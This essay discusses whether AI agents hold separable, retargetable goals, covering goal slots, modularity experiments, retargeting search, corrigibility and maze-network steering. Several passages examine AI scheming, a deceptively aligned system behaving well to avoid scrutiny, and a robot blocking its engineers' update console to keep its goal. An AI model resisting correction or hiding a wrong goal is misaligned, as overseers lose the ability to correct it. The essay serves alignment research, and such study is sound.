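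More recordings of the same goal help surprisingly little. Bateman and colleagues trained Push-T models on 3,000 and 300,000 expert episodes and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how much of the pusher and the block it predicted in the right place. On the behaviour of a weak imitator of the expert, a hundred times more data raised the score from 0.20 to 0.22. Adding 500 episodes chosen for what they would reveal about the effects of actions to the smaller set raised it from 0.20 to 0.34. But on a policy that pushed the block away from its goal, adding the 500 episodes raised the score only from 0.15 to 0.17, while training on the 300,000 expert episodes raised it to 0.20. The best data to add therefore depends on which new goals the agent will have.

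### Goals inside models trained on text

A language model's training data also comes from people who wanted something, and their aims affect what they wrote. If g is the writer's aim, then

P(next words | text) = Σ_g P(g | text) P(next words | text, g).

Suppose sellers write half of all descriptions of old roofs and buyers' surveyors write the other half. Sellers call the roof "sound" 90% of the time, and surveyors do so 30% of the time. If a model can't tell the two groups apart, its best prediction is a 60% probability of "sound". A model that works out who is writing can predict 90% or 30% instead, which lowers its average loss by about 0.3 bits per description. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards it for representing people's aims, but not for sharing them.

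In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes argued that a model trained on human-made content should become very good at predicting typical human behaviour, norms and values. He counted this as an advantage. If someone asked the model how a person would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's in a world without advanced AI, the answer would tend to be a cure that works and that people would want. He also saw a drawback, because such a model predicts what flawed people would say, which may not be true.

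This model isn't goal-neutral by the definition used for robots. It would probably be better at predicting chess players who are trying to win than those who are trying to lose, because few people write about the latter. But a model can predict a goal well without pursuing it, just as a crime novelist can know what a murderer wants without wanting it too.

To test whether a model favours an aim or only represents it, one can start by changing whose aim the text describes. If the model only represents a seller's aim, that aim should stop affecting its output once the text makes clear that a surveyor is writing. Finding the aim represented inside the model isn't enough to show that the model favours it, since the sentiment neuron in a network trained on Amazon reviews represented both positive and negative sentiment.

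If a model predicts that roofs will be called "sound" too often, whoever is writing, it might be pursuing high house prices, or it might just have been trained on too much text by sellers. A distinguishing environment can separate these explanations, such as a text describing a sale in which calling the roof sound would lower the price. A model pursuing high prices would change its prediction, while a model with only a habit would still predict "sound". One such test is weak evidence because the model may have misinterpreted the situation, so the same pattern should appear across many ways of raising the price.

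The distinction is harder to maintain when a language model acts. If a developer's prompt describes a determined salesman and software carries out whatever the model predicts he would do next, the whole system pursues sales for as long as the prompt lasts, even if the model's weights favour no such goal. Byrnes's safety argument applied to a system that only answers questions, can't ask follow-up questions or request data, and stops learning after training, so it doesn't cover an agent that browses the web. The training text can also affect which character a model plays by default, and text about AI may matter especially because developers usually ask the model to be an AI assistant.

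### A test protocol

For the delivery robot, the basic test is to keep the warehouse the same, change the destination and compare the world model's errors:

1. Freeze the world model and choose two goals with the same physics, such as the east door and the west door.
2. Check that the positions, speeds and wheel commands needed for each goal occur in the training footage, then count how often they occur together.
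3. Record new trips to each door, with similar lengths, loads and amounts of contact. Compare the prediction errors, using the true positions as well as the camera images if possible.
4. Train a second model of the same design on balanced footage and test it on the same trips. If it also does worse on the way to the west door, that route is probably just harder to predict.
5. Hold the state fixed and change the action. *MEND* (2026) offers a useful way to sort the errors, by separating predicted states that no action could produce from those that only a different action could produce. A robot that passes through a wall is an error of the first kind. A robot that goes east when told to go west is an error of the second kind, and this is the one to expect from biased behaviour.
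6. Plan a route to each door and see whether the robot gets there.

A language model needs a variation of this test, using matched passages that differ only in the writer's aim. The test compares how well the model predicts each version, again with a reference model in case one version is harder to predict.

Judging how the predicted video looks is a poor substitute for these steps. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, found that visual quality didn't identify good decisions. They developed a check that takes the predicted advantage of the planner's chosen action over each alternative and subtracts a penalty, which grows with the model's error and with how poorly the training data covers the actions being compared. In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, decisions that passed the check had an average regret (shortfall from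 the best available action) of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for those that failed.

If the robot's model fails the test, the engineers can use the count from step 2 to help choose the repair. In the corridor, where drivers went west 2% of the time, they could give each westward step 49 times the weight in training. Both directions would then count equally, and ignoring the action would again give a loss of 1.0. Kim and colleagues note that reweighting can correct for rare actions but not for absent ones. If nobody ever drove west, someone would have to record new data of westward driving.

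## Looking for a separate goal component inside a network

If a delivery robot has a separate goal component, an engineer can send it to the west door instead of the east by changing what that component contains. If its goal is spread across a few hundred habits, she will probably have to retrain it.

In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith described the first arrangement as a "goal-achieving engine" that is "cleanly separable" from a "goal slot". He was describing how some people talk about AIs that scheme against their developers, not claiming that real networks have this structure. Belrose and Pope (2024) quoted the passage in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* and argued that future networks probably won't have it either. Their main target was an argument that scheming is likely because so many possible goals would lead to it. Belrose later called the part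 about goals "an argument in the alternative", meant to answer one possible defense of that argument, but it matters more than the rest of the paper to anyone who hopes to edit an agent's goal.

### One engine for many goals

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in reply to Belrose and Pope that compression favors a goal slot. Neural networks often learn compact solutions that carry over to new cases, even when they have room to memorize the old ones. Wentworth expects them also to learn general-purpose search, with a slot for the goal, because one method that solves many problems takes less space than a separate method for each.

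A rough count of bits for the robot shows when this would work. Suppose the warehouse has 500 junctions with four possible turns at each. The habits for reaching one destination are a list of 500 turns at 2 bits each, or 1,000 bits. Naming one of 500 junctions takes about 9 bits, so a map that lists the four neighbours of every junction takes 500 × 4 × 9 = 18,000 bits. Suppose a program that finds routes on the map takes another 2,000. For a single destination, the map and route-finder take about twenty times as many bits as the habits. They take fewer bits than the habits once there are 21 destinations. For all 500, they take about 24,500 bits, including 9 bits to name each destination, while the habits take 500,000.

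If the robot has already learned its map from months of video pretraining, it only has to learn the route-finder, and the general solution requires less additional learning once there are three or more destinations. This is probably the best reason to expect a goal slot in an agent that learned mostly by prediction.

The count assumes that training favours whatever takes the fewest bits, which is only roughly true of neural networks. Wentworth himself thinks nobody understands search or the biases of neural networks well enough to formalise the compression argument. He also doubts, with low confidence, that internal general-purpose search is the compact solution in current architectures.

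*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay about reading what an AI knows, argues for separation by considering the world model rather than the goal. In its example, an AI plays chess against someone while arguing with them. A heated argument may distract the opponent, and a lost game may change their mood, so the AI does better if it pools what it knows about both. A planner can't tell in advance which facts will matter, so it needs access to all of them. If many processes look up the same concepts, those concepts should end up in a common format that stays stable over time.

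According to the essay, no such pressure acts on an agent's goals and heuristics, and their internals are probably ad hoc. The argument therefore supports a separate world model much better than it supports a separate goal component. For example, a warehouse robot could have a single well-organized map of the warehouse and many ad hoc habits that all use it.

The essay acknowledges that the evidence is mixed even for the world model. ROME, a technique for editing facts in language models, can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the model kept its facts about Rome in one place, it should then mention the tower when asked about Rome, but it doesn't. The essay attributes this partly to researchers not yet recognizing the unified model and partly to unification becoming useful only in more capable systems. These explanations could be true, but they aren't evidence that a unified model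 exists.

### The cost of keeping a goal separate

Beren Millidge, whom Belrose and Pope quote at length, argues that full separation is inefficient. The agent has to learn and keep information that doesn't matter for its current goal, in case another goal needs it. A robot that only ever goes to the east door, for example, gains nothing from remembering the western aisles. The agent also can't take shortcuts that work only for the current goal, or store solutions to recurring problems. Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules.

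This fits the single-destination case in the count above, where habits had a clear advantage. It fits less well when developers pretrain on everything, because prediction makes the network learn about the western aisles whatever its goal is. Even then, the robot has to keep that knowledge, and searching for a route at every junction takes longer than following a habit. LeCun's fast policy saves that time by reacting without planning.

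Belrose and Pope also argue that knowing a system's explicit internal objective might help us little in predicting what it will do. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model writes N possible plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The choice depends on which plans the language model tends to write as well as on the classifier, so the classifier, though it looks like a goal slot, works more like an adjustment to those tendencies.

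When N = 1, the classifier has no effect. When N = 10, a plan that the language model writes once in a million attempts has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the candidates, so it would almost never be selected even if the classifier scored it far above the others. The classifier therefore doesn't determine the goal on its own, whereas a true goal slot would.

Even with a very large N, Belrose and Pope expect the system to find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to scheme to avoid lawsuits, for example by blackmailing the hospital's managers, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and wouldn't give its most extreme scores to anything so elaborate. A patient who needed surgery still wouldn't get it, so the example is better evidence against scheming than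 against harm.

### Are goals more than summaries of behaviour?

A philosophical dispute underlies the engineering one. Belrose and Pope define *goal realism* as the view that goals explain behaviour and are more fundamental than it. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and that "it has the goal of X" is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour.

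Belrose and Pope illustrate the problem with realism using a frog example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Where small black dots are nearly always flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots eat equally well, so natural selection can't favor either. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think the mistake is to suppose that the frog has a goal that precise. They care about whether the frog behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

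The robot's twenty rewarded trips still fit a goal of reaching the parcel and a goal of reaching the east door equally well. But the network it already has will lead it to do something specific on the first morning the parcel is at the west door. A commenter in the thread under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* made a related objection, that training shapes behaviour in the situations it covers, but the system will also meet others.

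Another commenter compared two ways of describing a chess program. One is to list its behaviours, such as taking a knight with a bishop in one position and castling in another. The other is to say that it is trying to win, which is far shorter and can also predict moves in positions that aren't on the list. A summary of behaviour can therefore be very useful, but that doesn't show that the program has a component containing the goal of winning.

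Wentworth objected that reductionism about goals doesn't have to mean reducing them to behaviour, since a goal could instead reduce to some mechanism inside the system. Belrose and Pope had anticipated this in a footnote, where they argue that a goal can't change without changing what the agent would do in some possible situation. That seems right, but it is also true of a goal slot, whose purpose is to make behaviour depend on its content.

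Wentworth also rejected the argument that end-to-end training produces an undivided network. He pointed out that evolution trained organisms end to end, and they still became very modular. One of the post's two authors replied that "modularity" was too vague to be useful. Wentworth conceded that he had no good formal definition but didn't think this made the concept confused. He also thought goal reductionism was probably mostly true of language models, though false of humans.

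Humans are a difficult case for both sides. One commenter said that some people clearly have internal goals, and that some change to their brains would make them coherently pursue different ones. But the commenter wasn't sure "goal slot" described this well, and such a change could involve a great many connections at once.

### Where the two sides predict different things

A robot trained to reach a single destination hardly helps us decide between the compression argument and the cost argument, because both lead us to expect habits. A better test is a robot first trained on months of video and then on hundreds of destinations.

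If compression produced a general engine with a separate slot for the goal, changing that one small component should redirect the robot everywhere. The robot should turn correctly even at junctions it never visited on a rewarded trip, and it should predict the video as well as before. If the robot instead has a collection of heuristics, the same change should work in some aisles and fail in others, where the old heuristics would still control its turns. Sending it to a new door might also require many small changes to different parts of the network.

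Getting to the east door from an unfamiliar starting point is weaker evidence of a separate goal component. It suggests that the robot plans, but a planner's destination can be so mixed into its calculations that nobody can replace it. The reductionist view also leaves some predictions open. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that training data can contain contradictory patterns of goal-directed behaviour, and that they don't know which will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

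### Goals in behaviour and goals in mechanisms

Researchers looking for a goal inside a network must first decide what would count as finding one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, compare two approaches. The behavioural definition they discuss, from MacDermott and others, treats decisions as directed at a utility function (a score for outcomes) to the extent that they can be predicted well by assuming the agent is optimizing that function. A mouse that turns towards the cheese at every junction of a maze scores high, while one that wanders at random scores zero. In the mechanistic approach, researchers look for goals in the internal state, for example by training a classifier on a network's activity.

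The claim that an agent has a goal slot is about its internal mechanism. A robot with a goal slot and a robot with 500 well-chosen habits could make the same trips to the east door and get the same behavioural score, but only the first would be easy for an engineer to redirect.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to both approaches. If every path in the maze leads into a black hole, a wandering mouse follows an optimal strategy for reaching it, and whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the researcher models its choices. Behaviour also doesn't determine how to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

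A goal can be hard to find inside a network because different networks can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. A network can also pursue a goal without fully representing it, just as a mouse could reliably find cheese while representing only "something yellow". Rajcic and Søgaard also cite work by El-Gaby and others, which found that mice encode their progress through a task and don't need an explicit representation of the goal. A robot that worked this way could be very good at reaching the east door without having a separate component that represented "east door".

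Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, to show that goals can't simply be read from a network. They then trained separate classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights, and these did no better than chance. This is a useful warning about raw weights, but the networks weren't agents and their tasks were goals only in a loose sense. Reordering a network's internal neurons also rearranges its weights without changing the function it computes, so a method that examined what the neurons do might succeed where this one failed.

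Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they recommend studying agents in realistic simulations. Their argument does show that no measurement will identify a uniquely correct description of a goal. The engineer doesn't need one, as long as she can distinguish the goal "parcel" from the goal "east door".

### Measuring modularity with weight masks

Here, a network is modular if different parts of it do different jobs and one job can be disabled without disabling another. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) developed an early test of this in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. They froze a trained network, gave each weight a switch, and trained the switches to turn off as many weights as possible while the network still performed one chosen task. The weights that stayed on were the module for that task.

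They looked for two properties. *Specialization* means that the network uses different modules for very different functions. *Reuse* means that it uses the same module whenever it needs the same function, which an engine that serves many goals must do.

One test of specialization used networks trained to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. An extra input specified the operation. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the middle, which suggests some specialization. When only the addition module was kept, a feedforward network, in which information flows only from input to output, tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. A recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, tended to give invalid answers in the same test, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

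To test for reuse, they trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks learned addition twice, although one adding module could have done both sums. After they removed the weights for the first sum, the feedforward network's accuracy on that sum fell to 20%, but it still got the second right 94% of the time. For the recurrent network, the figures were 2% and 100%.

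These results count against a simple version of the compression argument, in which networks automatically find the one general solution. The networks had room for two adders and learned two instead of sharing one. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing information to a shared module is hard to learn because the same weights have to route the data and transform it. They found a similar failure on a benchmark of text commands, where networks learned separate weights for particular combinations of commands, even though those combinations followed the same rules as the rest. But these were small networks on narrow tasks, and a large agent with thousands of goals would have much more to gain from sharing.

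### Modules in agents trained by reward

Developers can also encourage modules to form during training. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did this with agents that learned from reward in small grid worlds. They gave each neuron a position and penalized connections between distant neurons more heavily. During training, they also moved important neurons to positions that reduced the penalty on their connections.

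They then looked for groups of neurons with strong internal connections. For a group C, they define isolation as

I(C) = W_int / (W_int + W_ext),

where W_int is the total strength of the connections inside the group and W_ext the total strength of those that cross its boundary. A fully isolated group scores 1. Because wiring alone doesn't show what a group does, they also checked whether neurons in the same group tended to be active together, and then interfered with the groups directly.

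The modules controlled movement along different axes. In one agent, setting every parameter in a module to a large negative value reduced up and down moves by 95%. In an agent with a weaker penalty on distant connections, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%, so this agent's modules were less independent.

By the time modules emerged, average reward had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in two environments where the agent had to avoid moving obstacles, but by only 0.8% in one where it had to reach a particular key. This gives some support to Millidge's claim that separation has serious drawbacks. However, the penalty also removed about nine-tenths of each network's parameters, so the drop in reward may be due to the networks' smaller size as much as their modular structure.

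Of the three environments, the key environment comes closest to testing for a separate goal component. It has two keys, and an input specifies which one the agent should fetch. Both movement modules kept using that input no matter how strongly the researchers penalized distant connections. The agent's skills were therefore split into modules, but its goal, which both skills depended on, was not.

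### Modules that don't line up with neurons

A goal component might exist without having any neurons of its own. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, offer a way to look for such components. Let h be the activity of a layer, written as a list of numbers with one for each neuron. They look for a matrix Q that turns h into

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest],

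where z_A serves one function, z_B serves another, and z_rest holds everything else. They define three kinds of modularity by the kind of Q that achieves this:

- *Unit-level modularity*: Q only reorders the neurons, so each function must have its own neurons.
- *Orthogonal modularity*: Q can also rotate the activity, which mixes neurons but keeps all distances and angles the same.
- *Linear modularity*: Q can be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions.

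Each kind includes the one before it. To see what rotation adds, suppose two of the robot's neurons carry its destination g and its position p mixed together:

h₁ = (g + p)/√2 and h₂ = (g − p)/√2.

Suppose two neurons encode a destination g and a position p as h₁ = (g + p)/√2 and h₂ = (g − p)/√2. Silencing either neuron damages both pieces of information. But a rotation gives each its own coordinate, since (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = g and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = p. An engineer can then set the g coordinate to zero and rotate back, which removes the destination and leaves the position intact. If instead h₁ = g + p and h₂ = p, no rotation separates the two, but a linear map does, because h₁ − h₂ = g.

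Besides a suitable Q, Saha and colleagues require a *double dissociation*, a standard of evidence from neuroscience. Removing z_A must damage function A and spare B, and removing z_B must do the reverse. The second test matters because A might be a fragile task that suffers from any damage.

This test used recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. It compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. The score is higher when each removal damages the intended task and spares the other. In networks whose neurons used the softplus response function, choosing neurons by their activity gave a score of 0.59, and rotation raised it to 0.73. In networks that used tanh, choosing neurons gave 0.00, the best reordering found gave 0.08, rotation gave 0.37, and a linear map gave 0.47.

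An engineer who searched the tanh networks neuron by neuron would have concluded that they had no modules. So failing to find "goal neurons" in an agent is weak evidence that it has no goal component. The result also supports Wentworth's reply about end-to-end training, since nobody designed these networks to be modular. But two unrelated tasks are an easy case, because an agent's goal and its knowledge have to work together every time it chooses an action.

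For pretrained vision and language models, Saha and colleagues used a weaker test. They checked whether images with the same style were close together in the style part of z, and images with the same content in the content part. In one vision model, the style part found style matches 1.1 times as often as the content part when Q only reordered neurons, 7.2 times as often when Q was a rotation, and 16.1 times as often when Q was a linear map. Language models also separated syntax from meaning much better once Q could mix neurons. These tests show how the models organize information, but not whether they use the parts independently. Saha and colleagues suggest behavioural tests as the next step.

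### Testing for a goal instead of a skill

None of these three studies separated goals from beliefs. Csordás and colleagues separated operations such as addition and multiplication, Soligo and colleagues separated directions of movement, and Saha and colleagues separated tasks and kinds of information. The nearest things to goals were the inputs that selected addition or multiplication in one study and named a key in another. Anyone can change such goals from outside the network, as a user can change a language model's prompt, but a goal that training has left in the weights is a harder case.

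A double dissociation between a goal and a world model is difficult to show even in principle. If the engineer removes the robot's goal component, the robot should still predict the video well but no longer head for the east door. If she removes the world model, the robot's predictions will fail, but it will also stop reaching the door, because it can't reach any destination without knowing the warehouse. To show that the goal survived, she would need a way to read the robot's destination without watching it drive.

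The first half of the test is ambiguous too, because a robot with a damaged motor controller would also predict the video perfectly and go nowhere. Replacing the component's content is more informative than removing it. Suppose the engineer puts "west door" where she thinks the destination is stored, and the robot then drives competently to the west door from all over the building. Changing a motor controller couldn't produce that result.

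## Changing an agent's goal by retargeting its search

If an engineer could find a robot's destination inside its network and overwrite it, they could correct a bad goal without more training. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed doing this to AI systems in general, a strategy he called "Just Retarget the Search". He had noticed that people who present complicated alignment schemes often add that the scheme would work better with good interpretability tools, which reveal what a network represents and computes. He argued that with tools that good, developers could skip the scheme and set the goal directly.

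### The three operations

The proposal assumes that natural abstractions exist, so that the system's world model has concepts people would recognize. It also assumes that training produces a mesa-optimizer with a retargetable search, one that can work towards a different goal without retraining. Developers would then:

1. Find the internal concept that corresponds to the goal they want, such as what the user intends.
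2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

The delivery robot's engineers would find its concept of a parcel and the process that compares routes, then make that concept the target of the process in place of "east door". They wouldn't need to reward any trips with the parcel at the west door.

Retargeting the search would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because training would no longer determine which goal the search pursues. It would leave the outer alignment problem, since someone still has to choose the target. If the engineers choose "parcel" and forget to specify that it should arrive intact, the robot will fetch crushed parcels as competently as intact ones. Wentworth didn't think the strategy was robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could then be disastrous. He wanted targets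 that fail gracefully.

He also thought the first operation would probably require engineers to write the target in the system's own internal language, rather than just pick a concept from a list. He expected some targets to be easier to write than others, and guessed that "user intention" would be easier than "human values".

Wentworth argued that if either assumption fails, many rival schemes probably fail too, and that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The second point is only partly reassuring, because a system made of many heuristics might still pursue the wrong goal competently enough to do damage, and engineers would then have no search to retarget.

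Even if a search exists, it could be hard to find. *Searching for Search* argues that researchers have very little idea which algorithms to expect inside neural networks, and that the range of possible search algorithms is much wider than the usual examples suggest.

### What a general-purpose search would look like

Wentworth explained in a follow-up that by general-purpose search he meant any process that takes a goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that serves that goal well, however it finds the plan. Many readers had taken "search" more narrowly to mean guess-and-check, in which a system generates complete plans and throws away the bad ones.

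His example is someone planning a trip to the grocery store. If time is scarce, they first look for a gap in the calendar, then choose a store near where they'll be, and only later worry about getting the frozen food home. This spares them from imagining and comparing thousands of complete trips. Ignoring most constraints at first is called relaxation. In a maze, it means ignoring the walls, so that the shortest path to any place is a straight line. The length of that line is a useful estimate for guiding a search that does respect the walls. This heuristic works for any destination, so it depends on the environment and hardly at all on the goal.

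A good search also breaks a problem into smaller ones. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it might first look for routes to San Francisco or Sacramento on the way, so the same search has to accept new goals many times within a single plan. This strengthens the compression argument for a goal slot, which relied on the agent having many destinations, because even a robot that only ever goes to the east door may have to plan how to reach the ramp, the lift and the charger.

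If a search keeps setting itself new goals, Wentworth proposes that the engineer change only the goal of the outermost call, which starts the whole search, and let the search set its own subgoals. Overwriting every goal with "parcel" would stop the robot from planning a trip to the ramp. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the proposal with him in the comments, asked why training wouldn't already have put a fixed concept of reward in the outermost call. Shah later accepted the design as plausible, but he still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they trained on, with search playing a minor part.

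Shah also asked whether someone with complete access to an adult human's brain could retarget that person, and he expected not. Wentworth thought the answer was basically yes, because people already take on almost arbitrary jobs. For example, a colleague of his had built a prototype office, set moderation policies and shipped books abroad by Christmas. Wentworth added that most people spend most of their time acting on stored habits, so someone whose search had one permanent target would pursue it single-mindedly and behave quite unlike a normal human. If a neural network also acts mostly on stored habits, changing the target of its search may not change much of what it does.

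### How far selection can move a choice

Shah's main objection was that a model that can perform only 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then the process that proposes the plans has already done most of the selecting, and retargeting the comparison does not change that process.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a system draws N plans independently from some distribution and picks the one with the highest score, with no ties. Let u be the fraction of possible proposals that a plan beats. For a single random proposal, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, it has the density N u^(N−1). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, is then

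∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) ln(N u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Ties can only reduce this. Picking the best of 16 plans moves the choice by at most 2.6 bits, and picking the best of 1,000 moves it by at most 8.5 bits. The limit is the same whatever the scores measure, so a new goal can't move the choice any further than the old one could.

Suppose only one in a thousand of the robot's proposed routes leads to the west door. If the robot always went west, its behavior would be about 10 bits away from its proposals. If an engineer changes the selection step to prefer the west door, a robot that compares 16 routes will go west only 1.6% of the time, because usually none of the 16 leads there. It will go west 63% of the time if it compares 1,000 routes, and 99% of the time if it compares about 4,600.

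The same limit applies to the hospital planner in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, in which a language model writes N plans and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the hospital swaps in a classifier that predicts how well the patient will recover and N is 16, the chosen plans will still mostly reflect what the language model tends to write. If N is in the millions, the new classifier has more influence, but the system will also find plans that exploit its mistakes, just as constant cleaning exploited the mistakes of the old one. Retargeting therefore has little effect unless the search is strong, and a strong search needs a target with very few errors.

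A few bits can still be valuable. If the quality of plans follows a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. One commenter made a similar point in Shah's thread, while agreeing with him that proposals contribute most to solving any large problem. The new goal benefits only if the proposals differ in how well they serve it. If all 16 proposals are routes to the east door, choosing among them won't help the agent reach the west door.

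Wentworth replied that the objection applies to guess-and-check, not to the kind of search he had in mind. The same formula shows how much the search method matters. Suppose a route has 20 junctions and the robot can consider 80 proposals. Choosing the best of 80 complete routes shifts the result by at most 4.9 bits. Choosing the best of 4 proposed turns at each junction also uses 80 proposals, but allows a shift of up to 0.9 bits per junction, or about 18 bits in all. That is more than enough to redirect a robot with eastern habits. However, choosing turn by turn requires a heuristic for judging unfinished routes.

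### Heuristics that serve only one goal

A standard search method called A* shows what can go wrong. At each step, it examines the place with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the distance travelled so far and h is a heuristic estimate of the distance left. Put the robot in the middle of a long corridor, with 50 junctions on each side and a door at each end. Suppose its h is a stored estimate of the distance to the east door. An engineer changes the goal to the west door but doesn't touch h. Each junction to the east has f = 50, because every step adds one to g and takes one from h. The first junction to the west has f = 1 + 51 = 52. The search therefore examines all 50 eastern junctions before it tries the first western one. It does find the west door in the end, but if the robot has time to examine only 60 junctions, it never will.

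Shah made this objection in general terms. Retargeting A* requires changing the heuristic along with the goal, and he expected the heuristics of powerful systems to be very specialized. Wentworth replied that relaxation can generate a suitable heuristic for each new goal. If the robot's heuristic is the straight-line distance to its current destination, changing the destination automatically changes the heuristic.

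Another commenter argued that Stockfish, a chess engine, is a more realistic example. Stockfish searches, but it owes much of its strength to heuristics that estimate whether a move is likely to win. Those heuristics and its table of solved endgames would not help it maximize the number of pawns it ever had. Finding equally good heuristics for that goal would probably take a separate learning process. The commenter also expected specialized heuristics to multiply the speed of a search rather than add a little to it, so a retargeted system could fall far behind its specialized rivals.

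Others in the thread replied that the most dangerous systems will be general ones, which must already cope with many tasks, and that a retargeted system might pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. How well that works depends on how much competition the system faces. Another suggestion was to use the same tools only for detection. If engineers could see that a search had the wrong target, they could restart training and adjust it until the target was right. This takes more work than editing the target directly, but it lets the system learn heuristics for its new goal.

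Both sides describe heuristics that agents do learn. The robot's map of the warehouse is useful for any destination. The value head in Dreamer 4 and the critic in LeCun's design are closer to Stockfish's evaluation function, because each is tied to one objective. An engineer who changed that objective would also have to replace or retrain the value head or critic.

### Systems that are unfinished or that resist

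Wentworth expected engineers to retarget a system repeatedly during training, even while its search was only partly formed, so that a misaligned system wouldn't develop before they intervened. But when the search is only partly formed, there may not be a single process to find. Later training could also undo an edit if the new goal earned less reward than the old one.

A capable system could also have reasons to protect its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) formalizes goals that accept updates. It defines a goal as a pair G = (R, γ), where R is a reward function and γ determines how much future reward counts. The agent's goal is part of the state of the world, so the agent's actions can affect whether the goal changes. A goal is corrigible if the best actions would always be the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive any update sent through designated channels.

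Suppose the robot's goal gives it one point for each visit to the east door, with no discount for later visits. It has time for 100 visits, but after the tenth, the engineers will use a console to send it to the west door instead. It could block the console, but would lose five visits doing so. It would then make 95 visits to the east door, compared with 10 if it left the console alone, so blocking scores higher under its current goal. If it were guaranteed to keep that goal through the update, it would do best to leave the console alone and make all 100 visits. The guarantee changes the best action, so this goal isn't corrigible.

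Rewriting a network's internals has the advantage that the network doesn't have to accept the update. A system that understood its situation would have to resist before the edit, for instance by behaving so well that nobody looked for a wrong goal, as a deceptively aligned robot would. The tools would then have to find the goal in the network's internals without any suspicious behaviour as a clue, and the edit would have to reach every place where the old goal had an effect.

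### Moving the cheese inside a maze-solver

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried a simple version of retargeting in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with reward alone. It has 3.5 million parameters and moves a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

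Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Always guessing that it would choose the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided, was right 82.4% of the time. They conclude that the network has more than one goal and that the context affects which one it pursues. This would be a problem for an engineer looking for a single destination to overwrite.

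About halfway through the network, activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, activity was high where the cheese was. To test what these 11 channels did, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the dividing point in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

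They then set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated the average probability per step of moving directly to that square. This averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and only 0.695 with all 11 edited. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would go straight down a ten-step path only about 1% of the time, although it could still arrive after some wrong turns.

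Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner, because the network still tended to head for that corner, which interfered with the new target.

The edit might be better described as changing a belief than a goal, although Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations. The network acted as if the cheese were somewhere else, but the mouse still sought cheese rather than, say, the exit. Moving the cheese could produce the same result without any change to the network. The edit is still useful for control, and it shows that a tiny change can redirect competent behaviour. However, Wentworth proposed changing what the search is for, which this experiment didn't test.

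### Planning in Sokoban and reflexes in Craftax

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. *Searching for Goals* summarizes studies by Taufeeque and others (2024 and 2025) and by Bush and others (2025) of a Sokoban agent trained by reward, with no built-in model of the game. The researchers found that the agent had learned to plan many moves ahead with a form of bidirectional search, which works forwards from the current position and backwards from the end.

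This supports the assumption that training can produce internal search, but not the stronger assumption that the search is retargetable. Retargeting is infeasible in the Sokoban environment because every level has the same objective. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to store that objective in a replaceable form.

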